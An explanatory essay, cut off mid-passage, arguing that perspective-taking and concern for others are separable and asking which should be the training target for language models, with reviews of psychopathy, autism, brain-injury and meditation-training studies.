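# Separating Perspective-Taking from Concern for Others as a Training Target for AI

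## The distinction and the question it raises for AI training

Perspective-taking is the ability to work out what another person believes, wants or feels. Concern is the motivation to help another person for that person's own sake. People commonly call both empathy, and the two often occur together, but a person can be good at perspective-taking and lack concern. The difference matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend and without harming them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which learn from human writing, and people use them to discuss their worries, health and money. Developers have to decide how to handle a model's skill at perspective-taking and whether to also train something that functions as concern.

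An elderly man waiting for heart surgery is afraid that he will die and leave his wife short of money. A fraudster who phones him hears this fear, works out that he will sign almost anything that promises to protect her, and hurries him so that he doesn't call his son first. The nurse on his ward hears the same fear. She notices that he nods at explanations he hasn't followed, so she slowly explains the operation again and asks whether he would like his son there. Both understand him correctly, but only the nurse wants things to go well for him. The psychologist Paul Bloom (2016), in *Against Empathy*, treated this kind of understanding as a form of intelligence, as useful to con men and torturers as to people who want to improve the world.

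### Four components

The fraudster and the nurse share the capacity for perspective-taking, which psychologists also call cognitive empathy, theory of mind or mindreading. Batson (2009), in *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans*, noted that chess players and negotiators use it to thwart the person whose mind they are reading. In a comment on that essay, the primatologist Frans de Waal gave the example of the fraudster Bernie Madoff, who in his view understood what people wanted so as to exploit them better.

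Affective sharing means coming to feel something like what another person feels because they feel it. The man in the next bed may grow frightened as he listens, with little idea what his neighbour fears and no thought of helping him. The nurse may not share the fear at all. Bloom argued that doctors who feel their patients' suffering burn out, and that the best medical staff understand and care about patients without feeling their pain. He had gone to several doctors with an uncle who had cancer, and the uncle liked the ones who were confident and clear and did not mirror his anxiety. This anecdote is weak evidence about medicine in general, but the experience is recognisable.

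Batson traced concern (in his terms, empathic concern) to perceiving that someone is in need and valuing that person's welfare for its own sake. On this account, concern doesn't require sharing the person's feelings. The nurse can be concerned for her patient when he is under anaesthetic and has no feelings she could share; Batson's own example was an unconscious accident victim. De Waal held that the other's situation resonates in us and becomes partly our own, which Batson took to mean that we must feel *as* another feels before we can feel *for* them. If de Waal is right, a machine without feelings lacks the foundation of human concern. Batson's account at least leaves open the possibility that such a machine could have a counterpart of concern that involves no sharing.

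An experiment by Batson and colleagues gives his side some support. Undergraduate women read about a volunteer helping "Kayla" recover from a badly broken leg. Depending on the version, Kayla was a fellow student, a small child, an adult dog or a puppy. The women rated the student as the most like themselves but reported the least concern for her (4.25 on a seven-point scale, against 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy). Concern therefore does not seem to depend on seeing oneself in the other. The result is weaker evidence about sharing, since a reader might also share the pain of a child or a dog.

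Concern can also exist alongside poor perspective-taking. A devoted brother may mistake a patient's silence for calm and chat to him about football. But concern requires some perception, because someone with no inkling that the patient is in need has nothing to respond to. A nurse must therefore read a patient at least a little to be concerned for him, whereas a fraudster can read people without any concern for them.

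Personal distress is discomfort at another's suffering that motivates a person to seek their own relief. A visitor who finds the man's fear unbearable and leaves the ward feels strong personal distress, and leaving is an easier way to relieve it than helping him. The psychologist Eric Stocks, writing in the same exchange as de Waal, said that people who catch an unpleasant emotion by imagining themselves in a victim's place tend to help only if they have no easier way to get rid of the feeling.

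Concern also doesn't always lead people to help more. Batson cited work by Mark Sibicky and colleagues in which helping someone benefited that person in the short term. For half of the participants, helping also risked harming the person in the long term. Within that half, the participants whom the experimenters had led to feel concern helped less. A researcher who only counted acts of help would have rated them as less caring.

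These separations are easy to miss because sharing, perspective-taking and compassion tend to occur together in everyday life. Depow and Inzlicht (2025) noted this pattern in *How Individual Differences in Empathy Predict Moments of Empathy in Everyday Life*, which analysed 7,343 short surveys in which 246 American adults reported on their last fifteen minutes. To observe one without the others, researchers need to study unusual people or run experiments.

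### Why "affective empathy" is too coarse a term for a machine

Clinical researchers often divide empathy into cognitive and affective, but the affective half covers several different things. *Impact of Aging on Empathy*, a review, defines emotional empathy as the capacity to feel either compassion or emotions similar to the other person's. *Feeling, caring, knowing* (Jones, Happé and colleagues, 2010) defines affective empathy as resonating with another's feelings, but in one of its main tests, boys rated how much they would *care* if their aggression made another child feel bad. A boy could have either response without the other, and his rating would not show which he had.

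Questionnaires add to the confusion, because two studies can both report on "affective empathy" and measure largely different things. The most widely used one, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, has scales for perspective-taking, empathic concern, personal distress and absorption in fiction. Researchers commonly count concern and distress as its affective part, and, as Depow and Inzlicht point out, none of its scales measures sharing others' feelings. The raters in Batchelder, Brosnan and Ashwin's *The Development and Validation of the Empathy Components Questionnaire (ECQ)* (2017) instead counted sharing as affective empathy and classed sympathy and personal distress as neither affective nor cognitive.

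Combining personal distress and concern for others into one score can hide real effects. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Differential roles of alexithymia components in linking autistic traits to personal distress*, surveyed 713 Chinese students and found that autistic traits correlated with more personal distress (r = 0.28) and slightly less concern (r = −0.13). Adding the two scores together would have obscured both findings, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this may be why earlier studies disagreed.

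The umbrella term is especially misleading for a language model. If a model feels nothing, it has no affective sharing or personal distress, so it would be judged to "lack affective empathy". That judgment doesn't settle whether the model takes people's welfare into account when choosing what to do. A *concern analogue* is whatever makes the model do so, and the term doesn't imply that the model has feelings. *Expressed warmth*, meaning kind or supportive wording in a reply, is separate, since a telephone fraudster can sound kind without caring about the victim.

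People disagree about whether AI systems feel anything. Landes and Everett, in *AI Should Develop Human Empathy, Not Replace It*, call AI empathy fake because present systems neither understand nor share our feelings. But the AI company Anthropic is open to the idea that its model might have some kind of consciousness or moral status, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles*. The questions about training don't depend on resolving this disagreement, because an analogue of concern would affect a system's choices in the same way whether or not the system felt anything.

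### How developers train a language model and look inside it

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Its output depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers first train the network on enormous quantities of text, adjusting the parameters to raise the probability of the piece that actually follows. This stage is called pre-training, and it lowers the total of −log *p*(next piece | text so far).

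People wrote most of the text used in pre-training, and predicting it well takes some grasp of minds. A swindled widow's next letter, for example, depends on what she still believes about the swindler. Pre-training rewards predicting both the swindler's patter and a nurse's reassurance, with no built-in preference for either. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Claude models should behave, Anthropic says it expects Claude to reason with human concepts by default because of the role of human text in its training. Those concepts include fraud as well as concern for others.

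In the second stage, developers train the network towards behaviour they prefer. They may give it sample conversations to imitate. They may also have it write two replies to the same prompt and ask a person or another model to judge which is better. TDWI (2026), a trade outlet, describes a version in which a separate model compares the replies against a written set of principles. Developers use these judgements to train a reward model to predict the judge's preferences, then use reinforcement learning to shift the language model towards replies that score well. They can also return to something like the first stage. For example, Anthropic has trained Claude on model-written documents that resemble ordinary pre-training text, including stories about AIs behaving admirably.

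A *training target* is the behaviour or internal property that developers want such a procedure to produce. They train on a proxy for the target, here the judge's preference, which is based only on text. If the target is concern, a model that gives weight to a frightened user's welfare and a model that has only learned a soothing style may answer a simple question with the same reply and earn the same reward. The two models behave differently only when soothing someone and helping them require different actions, as in Sibicky's experiment, and training data may contain few such cases.

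Researchers therefore also examine the network itself. As a model processes text, the internal activity of each layer is a long list of numbers, *h*. A *probe* is a simple classifier that reads a property from that activity. For example, researchers collect *h* for texts by frightened and calm writers, then fit weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w·h + b* is high for the first group and low for the second. If the probe also works on new texts, the model contains information about fear, but it may not use that information. A probe for other people's fear would also work equally well on the fraudster and the nurse.

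*Steering* and *ablation* are interventions on a model, so either can give evidence about causes, which a probe alone cannot. To steer, researchers add a fixed direction *v* to the activity while the model runs, replacing *h* with *h + αv*, where *α* sets the strength, and observe how the behaviour changes. To ablate, they remove or disable some of the parameters or activity, for instance by setting them to zero, and see what the model can no longer do. With either method, a heavy intervention can garble the model's output generally, which will make it fail tests of both perspective-taking and concern.

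### Single and double dissociation

To show that two abilities are separate, researchers look for cases in which one fails and the other does not. One such case is called a single dissociation, and it is weaker evidence than it looks. Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, repeats an example from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice in which a patient can read common words but not rare ones. This does not show that the brain has two reading systems, because rare words are harder to read and a single damaged system would fail on them first.

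A single dissociation is also compatible with one ability depending on the other. After brain surgery, the patient known as HM could repeat six digits in order but could not commit new events to long-term memory. This fitted the dominant theory of the 1960s, in which memories pass through the short-term store to reach the long-term one. On that theory, long-term memory needs everything short-term memory needs plus something more, which HM had lost. A later patient, KF, could repeat only the first of two spoken digits yet learned new material normally. This should have been impossible on the old theory, and researchers moved towards one with a second route into long-term memory.

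Like HM, the fraudster shows a separation in only one direction. He reads people without caring about them, which we would also expect if concern required intact perspective-taking plus something else. Evidence that concern can exist without intact perspective-taking has to come from the opposite case, a kind person who reads others badly. Clinicians have looked for the fraudster's profile in psychopathy and the opposite profile in autism.

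The two opposite cases, one in which A fails without B and one in which B fails without A, form a *double dissociation*. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term in 1955 for two patients with damage in different places and mirror-image deficits. Task difficulty alone cannot explain such a pair if the first patient does better than the second on one task and worse on the other. Shallice made this a requirement because a single system can otherwise produce what looks like a double dissociation. Suppose that one system supports both tasks, and that as damage increases, performance on the first task holds up and then collapses, while performance on the second declines steadily. A mildly damaged patient might score 95 on the first task and 60 on the second, and a severely damaged patient 10 and 20. Each patient does better on a different task, but the first patient beats the second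 on both, so different degrees of damage to one system explain all four scores.

Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, give a general argument, from work on visual awareness, for when two measures cannot depend on the same single quantity. Suppose both measures depend only on a quantity *s*, and neither ever falls as *s* rises. If the first measure rises between two conditions, *s* must have risen, so the second measure cannot have fallen. If one measure rises and the other falls, no single quantity of this kind can explain both. The argument is practical for work on AI because neither measure has to drop to zero.

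Even a double dissociation falls short of proof. Davies treats it as evidence that favours one explanation over others, and he lists some of the alternatives. Two tasks may rely on the same two parts of a system to different degrees, so that partial damage to either part produces one half of the pattern. Two patients may also be blind in different regions of the visual field without each region having a separate faculty of sight. Simulations with artificial neural networks, the class of systems that includes language models, have added to the list.

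### The two questions

The fraudster might have done less harm if he had been worse at reading people or had cared about his victim. Developers face a similar choice of training target. They could limit a model's perspective-taking so that it is less able to manipulate people, or they could leave that ability alone and train for a concern analogue. Alignment researchers can make a case for either approach. The first has an obvious drawback, since the nurse could not have noticed that her patient was nodding without understanding if she had been poor at reading him.

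The second question is whether anyone can measure and train a concern analogue on its own. The best evidence would be a double dissociation in a language model. One change would lower the model's perspective-taking scores while its choices still favoured people's welfare, as far as it could judge it. Another would alter those choices without affecting the scores. Researchers have an advantage over clinicians, who can study only the brain damage their patients happen to have, because they can make each change to a separate copy of one model and compare it with the original.

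Concern is harder to measure in language models than in people. Even in people, self-reports of empathy work poorly. In Depow and Inzlicht's data, questionnaires about general tendencies explained between 3 and 15 per cent of the variation in what people reported from day to day. A language model's self-reports have a further problem, because the training that shapes them also rewards kind wording. Better evidence would come from choices in which the kind-sounding answer differs from the one that is good for the person.

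## What studies of psychopathy, autism and brain injury show

Psychopathy is a pattern of personality traits that includes callousness, lack of remorse and a readiness to manipulate people. Autism is a developmental condition that affects social communication and involves restricted or repetitive interests. People with either can seem uncaring. According to the standard account, psychopathic people understand others but don't mind hurting them, while autistic people do mind but have more trouble working out what others think. If so, the two groups would form a double dissociation, meaning that perspective-taking and concern for others can each be impaired without the other.

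### The two profiles

In the first direct comparison, Jones and colleagues tested 96 boys aged 9 to 16 from mainstream schools, schools for boys with emotional and behavioural difficulties, and special units for autistic pupils. Twenty-one had psychopathic tendencies, meaning their teachers rated them high on both conduct problems and callous, unemotional traits. Another 21 had an autism diagnosis, 23 had conduct problems without the callous traits, and 31 served as a comparison group.

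To measure caring, the researchers asked each boy to imagine hurting another boy in eight short scenarios and to rate, from 1 to 4, how much he would care about the consequences. When the aggression was a means of getting something, the boys with psychopathic tendencies said they would care less about making the victim feel bad than the comparison boys did (p = .02). They placed more value on being the boss of the situation, and they expected to feel less bad about what they had done than the autistic boys did (also p = .02). The autistic boys answered much like the comparison boys. The researchers told the boys how the victim felt, so a boy who was poor at perspective-taking could still show that he cared.

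Two other tests measured perspective-taking. In the first, a picture story, a boy hides chocolate in his bag while a girl is out of sight. Participants said where she would think it was. After learning that she had watched him through the window, they said where he would expect her to look. Every boy with psychopathic tendencies scored the maximum of 14, while the comparison boys averaged 13.9 and the autistic boys 13.2. In the second test, participants described four animations in which two triangles move as if, for example, one were tricking the other. Raters scored how far each description referred to deliberate attempts to affect another mind. Out of 20, the comparison boys averaged 13.75, the boys with psychopathic tendencies 12.26 and the autistic boys 11.19.

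These results meet Shallice's requirement that each group outdo the other on something. The boys with psychopathic tendencies did better than the autistic boys on the chocolate story, and the autistic boys expected to feel worse about hurting someone. But the evidence that the boys with psychopathic tendencies had intact perspective-taking is weak. Nearly everyone got nearly everything right on the chocolate story, so it could not have revealed a mild weakness. On the animations, the boys with psychopathic tendencies scored roughly 0.6 standard deviations below the comparison boys on average, closer to the autistic boys' average. The difference from the comparison boys was not statistically significant, but with 21 boys in the group, a real deficit of that size could easily go undetected. Teachers had also picked these boys out partly for callousness, so their low scores for caring mostly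 confirm the teachers' judgement.

Lockwood, Bird and colleagues (2013), in *Dissecting empathy*, looked for the same pattern in 110 healthy adults aged 18 to 33, who filled in questionnaires about psychopathic and autistic traits. To measure affective sharing, the researchers asked participants to rate their own response to photographs of emotional faces on a nine-point scale from a smiling figure to a sad one. To measure perspective-taking, they asked participants to describe the triangle animations. Stronger psychopathic traits were associated with weaker sharing (r = −0.26) and had almost no relation to perspective-taking (r = −0.05). Stronger autistic traits were associated with weaker perspective-taking (r = −0.21), but their relation to sharing was smaller and not significant (r = −0.10).

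Psychopathic traits account for about 7 per cent of the variation in sharing, and autistic traits for about 4 per cent of the variation in perspective-taking. Each trait correlated significantly with only one of the two tasks, but that doesn't establish that its correlations with the two tasks differ. Williams's test, which compares two correlations that share a variable, can be applied to the published figures. It gives t = 2.07 (p ≈ .04) for psychopathic traits and t = 1.03 (p ≈ .3) for autistic traits, so the difference is significant only for psychopathic traits, and only barely. People who did well on one task also tended to do well on the other (r = 0.40), as one would expect of abilities that usually occur together.

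Jones and colleagues' affective measure assessed something close to concern for others, while Lockwood and colleagues' assessed sharing others' feelings. People with more psychopathic traits tended to score lower on both, but neither study shows whether callous people lack concern because they don't share others' feelings.

### Brain injury

People with psychopathic or autistic traits differ from others in many ways, usually since childhood. A brain injury can give cleaner evidence because it comes later and damages a particular place. In *Two systems for empathy* (2009), Shamay-Tsoory, Aharon-Peretz and Perry compared patients with damage to different parts of the frontal lobes. Poor emotional empathy was associated with damage to the inferior frontal gyrus, on the side of the frontal lobe, where Brodmann area 44 was critical. Poor cognitive empathy was associated with damage to areas 10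 and 11 of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the frontal lobe and near the midline. The researchers described this as the first direct evidence from lesions of a double dissociation between emotional and cognitive empathy.

The study by Shamay-Tsoory and colleagues found a double dissociation in the sense Teuber gave the term, which makes it the strongest single piece of evidence that the human brain handles perspective-taking and some kind of feeling for others separately. The study contrasted perspective-taking with a basic system for emotional contagion, which is affective sharing. A patient who no longer catches other people's fear might still want to help them, and the study doesn't rule that out.

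*Intersections and Divergences Between Empathizing and Mentalizing*, a later review, reaches nearly the reverse of the 2009 conclusion. It covers earlier experiments in which patients with ventromedial damage failed to grasp the feeling behind an ironic comment, and takes this as a sign that the region is necessary for affective empathy but not for cognitive empathy. Part of the conflict may come from the labels, because working out the feeling behind an ironic remark is perspective-taking about an emotion, which a researcher can classify as either kind of empathy. Another review, *Neuroscience, Empathy, and Violent Crime in an Incarcerated Population*, lists damage to the amygdala on both sides of the brain as a cause of reduced affective empathy. If injuries in different places can produce the same deficit, affective empathy probably depends on several parts working together.

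Clinicians have likened the personality change in patients with ventromedial damage to psychopathy, and some have called it "pseudopsychopathy". In *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?*, Scheffer, Reber and colleagues (2026) pointed out that such patients might empathise poorly because they can't do it accurately or because they no longer want to. A test that only scores right answers would not show which explanation is right.

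Zaki (2011) objected more generally to the two-system picture, because researchers had designed tasks to engage one system at a time and then cited the results as evidence that the systems were separate. In newer work with more natural social cues, the two systems became active together and influenced each other. Separation in the laboratory is therefore a poor guide to how independent the components are outside it, such as when a nurse talks to a frightened patient. This doesn't refute the lesion findings, since parts that normally work together can still fail one at a time.

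### Psychopathy with deficits in both

The standard account fits larger bodies of data less well. *Understanding empathy deficits and emotion dysregulation in psychopathy* (Burghart, Sahm and colleagues, 2024) cites two recent meta-analyses (pooled analyses of many studies) that found deficits in both kinds of empathy.

Campos, Pasion and colleagues (2022), in *Refining the link between psychopathy, antisocial behavior, and empathy*, pooled 477 records covering 142,692 people. Samples high in psychopathy scored 0.40 standard deviations below others on affective empathy and 0.22 below on cognitive empathy. If one person were picked at random from each group, the more psychopathic one would have the lower affective score about 61 per cent of the time and the lower cognitive score about 56 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The 0.22 gap is also much smaller than the one Jones and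 colleagues had too few boys to detect.

*No feelings for me, no feelings for you* (Burghart and Mier, 2022) combined results from one empathy questionnaire, the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, across 72 articles with 15,016 adult participants. Psychopathy correlated at −0.29 with concern (95 per cent interval −0.35 to −0.22) and at −0.22 with perspective-taking (−0.27 to −0.17). The intervals overlap, so on this evidence psychopathic people report about as large a deficit in perspective-taking as in concern.

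Psychopathy includes several traits, though, and they don't all have the same profile. One widely used questionnaire divides it into meanness (callous exploitation of others), boldness (fearlessness and social confidence) and disinhibition (impulsiveness and poor planning).

| Group or trait | Measure | Perspective-taking | Affective side |
|---|---|---|---|
| High psychopathy, Campos and colleagues | gap in standard deviations | −0.22 | −0.40 (affective empathy) |
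| Psychopathy overall, Burghart and Mier | correlation | −0.22 | −0.29 (concern) |
| Meanness, Burghart and Mier | correlation | −0.47 | −0.62 (concern) |
| Boldness, Burghart and Mier | correlation | −0.04 | −0.14 (concern) |
| Disinhibition, Burghart and Mier | correlation | −0.30 | −0.17 (concern) |

Mean people report little cognitive or affective empathy. The fraudster's profile, good at reading people but unconcerned for them, fits bold people better. Campos, Rocha and Barbosa (2023), in *Dissociating cognitive and affective empathy across psychopathy dimensions*, surveyed 515 adults and found that bold people reported better cognitive empathy than others and less affective empathy. But boldness includes confidence, and confident people may overrate how well they read others.

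That worry applies to most of this evidence. Burghart and Mier acknowledged that psychopathy questionnaires and the empathy questionnaire contain overlapping items, which would inflate the correlations because someone who admits to being cold on one form will admit it on the other. Clinicians can instead assess psychopathy with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which relies on an interview and on records of the person's life. In the few studies that reported results for its two factors, the correlations with self-reported concern were −0.02 and 0.02, though with intervals of nearly 0.3 on either side. Similarly, in a 2024 study by Burghart and colleagues, 50 patients from a forensic hospital scored far higher on psychopathy than 315 people from the community, yet reported no less empathy. The patients might have lacked insight into their own deficits, learned in therapy what to write, or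 misunderstood the questions.

### Ability and habit

Differences in the emotional content of test material may explain why psychopathic people perform normally in some perspective-taking experiments but score low on questionnaires. Lockwood and colleagues observed that every study they knew of linking psychopathy to poor perspective-taking had used material with emotional content. In a study described by Burghart and Mier, Mairead Dolan and Rachael Fullam gave offenders stories in which someone commits a social blunder. The psychopathic offenders noticed and understood the blunder as well as others did, but were worse at grasping how it made the affected person feel. On this view, psychopathy impairs the understanding of other people's feelings but not of their beliefs and plans. A psychopathic fraudster would be well able to predict that his victim won't call the bank, but perhaps less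 able to imagine how the victim will feel in the month afterwards.

Another explanation concerns when people make the effort to take someone else's perspective. Drayton and colleagues (2018), in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, tested 106 men in a high-security prison, whose psychopathy they had assessed with the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised. Each man looked at pictures of a human figure in a room with dots on the walls. On some trials he had to judge how many dots he could see, and on others how many the figure could see. Suppose he can see two dots but the figure can see only one. Most people are then slower to report their own two dots, because they register the figure's irrelevant view without meaning to. They are also slower to report the figure's one dot, because their own view interferes.

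The higher a prisoner's psychopathy score, the less the figure's view slowed him when he reported his own. When he had to report the figure's view, his own slowed him as much as it did anyone else. The psychopathic men could therefore take the figure's perspective when told to, but did so less when nobody asked. *Thinking about Others' Minds*, a study of boys with conduct problems and callous traits, reports Drayton and colleagues' proposal that this lets a psychopathic person avoid taking in the emotional consequences of his actions. He can consider what another person is thinking when it helps him reach a goal and ignore it otherwise.

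Counting dots is very different from considering a victim's feelings, and psychologists dispute what the task measures. *A review of level-1 visual perspective-taking* describes critics who attribute the interference to general processes of attention. People may look toward the wall the figure faces, as they would follow an arrow, without representing what the figure sees. If so, psychopathic prisoners might be good at ignoring distractions of any kind. Burghart and Mier describe a similar theory, in which psychopathic people concentrate on information relevant to their goal and ignore the rest, including a victim's distress.

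The distinction between ability and habit helps explain the meta-analyses. The questionnaire's perspective-taking scale measures how often people tend to consider another's point of view, and a person who rarely does this can still do it well. Similarly, some psychopathic people may have a capacity for concern that they seldom use. Burghart and Mier cite an experiment in which 22 parolees looked at pictures of people in pain. When the researchers told them to try to increase their concern, activity rose in brain areas linked to affective empathy, even in parolees with high psychopathy scores. The result is only suggestive, because the experiment had few participants and its outcome was brain activity.

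People can also get normal scores in unusual ways. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, a review, describes two experiments in which psychopathic or callous participants inferred others' emotions as accurately as other participants did, but their brains responded differently. In one, callous adolescents had a weaker amygdala response. The researchers averaged that response over the whole trial, so it might reflect the adolescents' first reaction to the picture rather than how they worked out the answer.

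### Trouble recognising one's own feelings

Alexithymia is difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions. It is common in autistic people and somewhat more common in psychopathic people than in others (r = 0.21 in Burghart and Mier's meta-analysis), and it can distort studies of empathy in both groups. When participants rate their own response to a photograph of a frightened face, someone who can't tell that his stomach has tightened with fear will report no response, and will seem not to share others' feelings. If many autistic people in a sample have alexithymia, researchers may mistake its effects for effects of autism. Lockwood and colleagues cite earlier work in which autistic people and controls no longer differed in empathy once the researchers had accounted for alexithymia. A later brain-imaging study found no such effect, but its participants varied much less in alexithymia,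 which would have made an effect harder to detect.

In Lockwood and colleagues' data, alexithymia was associated with weaker sharing of others' feelings but had no clear relation to perspective-taking. Controlling for alexithymia only slightly weakened the link between psychopathic traits and sharing (the standardised coefficient went from −0.25 to −0.21). The link between autistic traits and perspective-taking also weakened a little and was no longer quite statistically significant (p = .065). Alexithymia therefore doesn't account for the two profiles, although the autistic one was weak to start with.

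Burghart and colleagues asked whether psychopathy lowers empathy partly through alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying and describing one's own feelings. Among their 315 community participants, the path through alexithymia made up about a quarter of the total association between psychopathy and lower empathy, so the rest needs another explanation. All the measures came from one sitting, so the data can't show which trait came first. At most, some callous people may respond weakly to others' feelings because they have trouble identifying their own.

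### Concern in autistic people

If the standard account is right, some autistic people should be kind but bad at reading others. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* (Maguire, Warman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 studies. In adults, autism went with lower cognitive empathy and psychopathy with lower affective empathy, as the standard account predicts. In children, autism again went with lower cognitive empathy alone, but the findings on callous traits were less clear. In one study of 163 young children in Cyprus, callous traits and autistic traits each went with lower cognitive empathy, but only callous traits went with lower affective empathy.

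The review also found that autistic people scored higher than the general population on callous and unemotional traits. In a sample of 211 autistic adolescents, 22 per cent passed a cut-off that should pick out only the top 6 per cent. Some people may have both autism and psychopathic traits, and one earlier study found that autistic boys who also had psychopathic tendencies did poorly on both kinds of empathy. The questionnaires could also be misleading, because parents usually fill them in and may tick "unemotional" for a child whose face shows little emotion. Maguire and colleagues called for better ways of identifying psychopathic traits in autistic people.

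*Moral Agency, Rules, and Temporality* (Coelho, Bonatti and colleagues, 2022) describes a philosophical dispute about Jim Sinclair, an autistic person who saw someone sobbing, reasoned about what to do and decided to touch her. Sinclair then adopted a rule that a crying person should be touched for comfort. Jeanette Kennett attributed this response to reason and a sense of duty, because she thought that autistic and psychopathic people both lack full empathy but only psychopathic people are indifferent to others. Her critics replied that Sinclair would not have looked for a rule without first being affected by the woman's distress. Coelho and colleagues analysed ten autobiographies by autistic people and sided with the critics. However, people who publish their life stories are an unusual group, and the stories can't show what the writers would have done had they not been affected by others'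 feelings. Both sides accept that Sinclair wanted to help and didn't know how, which is the reverse of the fraudster's situation.

Another objection is to the word "deficit". The autistic sociologist Damian Milton has argued that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, but only autistic people's errors count as a symptom because non-autistic people are the majority and design the tests. The triangle animations are open to this criticism. Raters gave more points for descriptions that involved acts such as tricking and persuading, and the autistic boys in Jones and colleagues' study gave fewer of these, but the four groups did not differ significantly in how well their descriptions matched what the animators had intended. The chocolate story is harder to dismiss in this way, because the question of where the girl thinks the chocolate is has a right answer. On that test, however,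 the autistic boys fell short by less than one point out of 14.

If Milton is right, autism is weaker evidence of impaired perspective-taking, and researchers should test how well autistic people read one another before concluding that the impairment is general. A weaker case for separating concern from perspective-taking remains. An autistic woman who misreads her non-autistic colleague but still wants him to be all right shows concern for someone she has not understood, whatever the reason for the misunderstanding.

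### Low empathy and harm

A lack of concern is a poor general explanation of harmful behaviour, even though the fraudster's case suggests that explanation. Besides samples high in psychopathy, Campos and colleagues' meta-analysis covered groups high in antisocial behaviour, such as aggression and rule-breaking. These groups scored 0.43 standard deviations below comparison groups on cognitive empathy, but only 0.11 below on affective empathy. With a gap of 0.11, a randomly chosen antisocial person would score lower than a randomly chosen member of the comparison group about 53 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. The psychopathic traits closest to antisocial behaviour also correlated only weakly with both kinds of empathy, between −0.03 and −0.21.

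Jones and colleagues' third group supports the same conclusion. The 23 boys with conduct problems but without callous traits did not differ from the comparison boys on any measure of caring or perspective-taking, although their teachers reported far more bad behaviour. People hurt others out of anger, impulse, fear or need, and some of them care and are sorry afterwards. Personal distress may even contribute to such behaviour, as when someone who can't bear another's crying lashes out to make it stop. Burghart and Mier found slightly more personal distress in disinhibited people, and earlier researchers had repeatedly linked it to antisocial behaviour.

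Psychopathy may matter more for the worst harms. Campos and colleagues cite an estimate that people with strong psychopathic traits make up about 1 per cent of the population and commit about half of the most serious crimes. They also cite more recent studies in which about half of prison inmates had low levels of psychopathy and only 7 per cent had the full set of traits. Even the first estimate would not separate the effect of low concern for others from that of fearlessness and poor self-control, which are also part of psychopathy. Prison samples are also biased because they leave out offenders who were not caught. Fraudsters who read people well are less likely to be in these samples, which would make antisocial people as a group look worse at perspective-taking than they are.

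Antisocial groups were worse than other people at both perspective-taking and feeling for others, and the gap was larger for perspective-taking. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that poor mindreaders are safer. Low intelligence, drug use or a hard childhood could produce both the poor scores and the offending, so the result doesn't show that better perspective-taking would make anyone behave better, but it also gives no reason to expect that worse perspective-taking would.

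### Separable failures and the making of concern

Studies of adults with brain injuries can't establish whether people could develop concern for others without perspective-taking. A patient who lost much of his perspective-taking at fifty and remained kind would show that concern can continue without it. But he might have needed it as a boy to become kind, by learning over many years what hurt other people and what helped them. Similarly, people who become deaf in old age usually go on speaking clearly, but this doesn't show that a child can easily learn to talk without hearing.

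Autism bears more directly on whether concern needs perspective-taking to develop, because it is present from early childhood. If autistic children come to care about others as much as their classmates do, concern can develop without typical perspective-taking. It may still require a fair amount of perspective-taking, which the autistic boys who scored 13.2 out of 14 on the chocolate story had. No group in these studies grew up with concern for others but almost no ability to work out what they think or feel.

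Clinicians observe concern for others being lost, or failing to develop, in a species that normally has it. Human infants can feel pain, form attachments to the people who feed them, and have other evolved traits. A lack of concern in some adults doesn't show which of these produced concern in the rest. A language model has a different history, so its developers can't assume that it has concern by default and will keep it as long as they damage nothing.

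The studies also compare people without trying to change them. Jones and colleagues suspected that teaching callous boys to recognise emotions might only make them better at manipulating their victims, but they did not train anyone. Testing whether concern can grow while perspective-taking stays the same requires an experiment that tries to change one of the two.

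## Training experiments with people

Studies of patients show that perspective-taking and concern for others are separable, since one can be impaired without the other. Psychologists have also tried to raise them in healthy adults, mostly with exercises adapted from meditation. If one kind of training raised only concern and another only perspective-taking, the two abilities would also be separate training targets, at least in people.

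### The ReSource project

The largest of these experiments is the ReSource project, which the neuroscientist Tania Singer and her colleagues ran in Germany between 2013 and 2016 with 332 healthy volunteers aged 20 to 55. It had three modules of three months each. The Presence module trained attention through breathing meditation and a slow mental scan of the body. The Affect module trained care for others, and the Perspective module trained perspective-taking. Each module began with a three-day retreat, followed by weekly two-hour classes and daily practice at home.

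In the Affect module, participants pictured someone they easily felt warmly toward, such as a baby or a kind friend, and silently wished that person well. They then did the same for people they felt neutral about, people they found difficult and finally everyone. They also told a partner, who listened in silence, about a hard moment in their day and something they were grateful for. In the Perspective module, participants watched their own thoughts come and go. They also worked in pairs, where the speaker retold an event as if one side of their personality, perhaps an anxious one, had been in charge, and the listener tried to work out which side was speaking and what it wanted and believed.

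After Presence, 80 people took Affect and then Perspective, and 81 took them in the reverse order. Another 81 took only Affect, and 90 took the tests without any training. The researchers could therefore compare Affect with Perspective as well as with no training. This matters because any course with a friendly teacher and daily exercises might make people feel kinder.

Trautwein, Kanske and colleagues (2020), in *Differential benefits of mental training types for attention, compassion, and theory of mind*, tested participants before training and near the end of each module. Participants watched 15-second videos of people telling stories from their lives, some neutral and some about great suffering. After each video they rated their own mood and how much compassion they felt, then answered a multiple-choice question. For half of the videos, the question was about what the speaker thought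 or intended, which gave a score for perspective-taking. The researchers had told participants that compassion meant feelings of care, warmth and benevolence, so the rating measured warmth towards the speaker and not whether the participant would have helped.

Compassion rose most after Affect, although the size of the gain depended on the order of the modules. People who took Affect straight after Presence gained 0.68 standard deviations more than the untrained group did over the same months. The gain was 0.22 for those who took Affect last and 0.13 for those who took only Affect, and neither was statistically significant on its own. Perspective also raised compassion, by 0.36 standard deviations in the group that took it second. Affect's overall advantage over Perspective was barely significant (p = .049) and came from the neutral videos. The two modules did not detectably differ on the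 videos about suffering, which are the better test of concern if concern is a response to someone in need.

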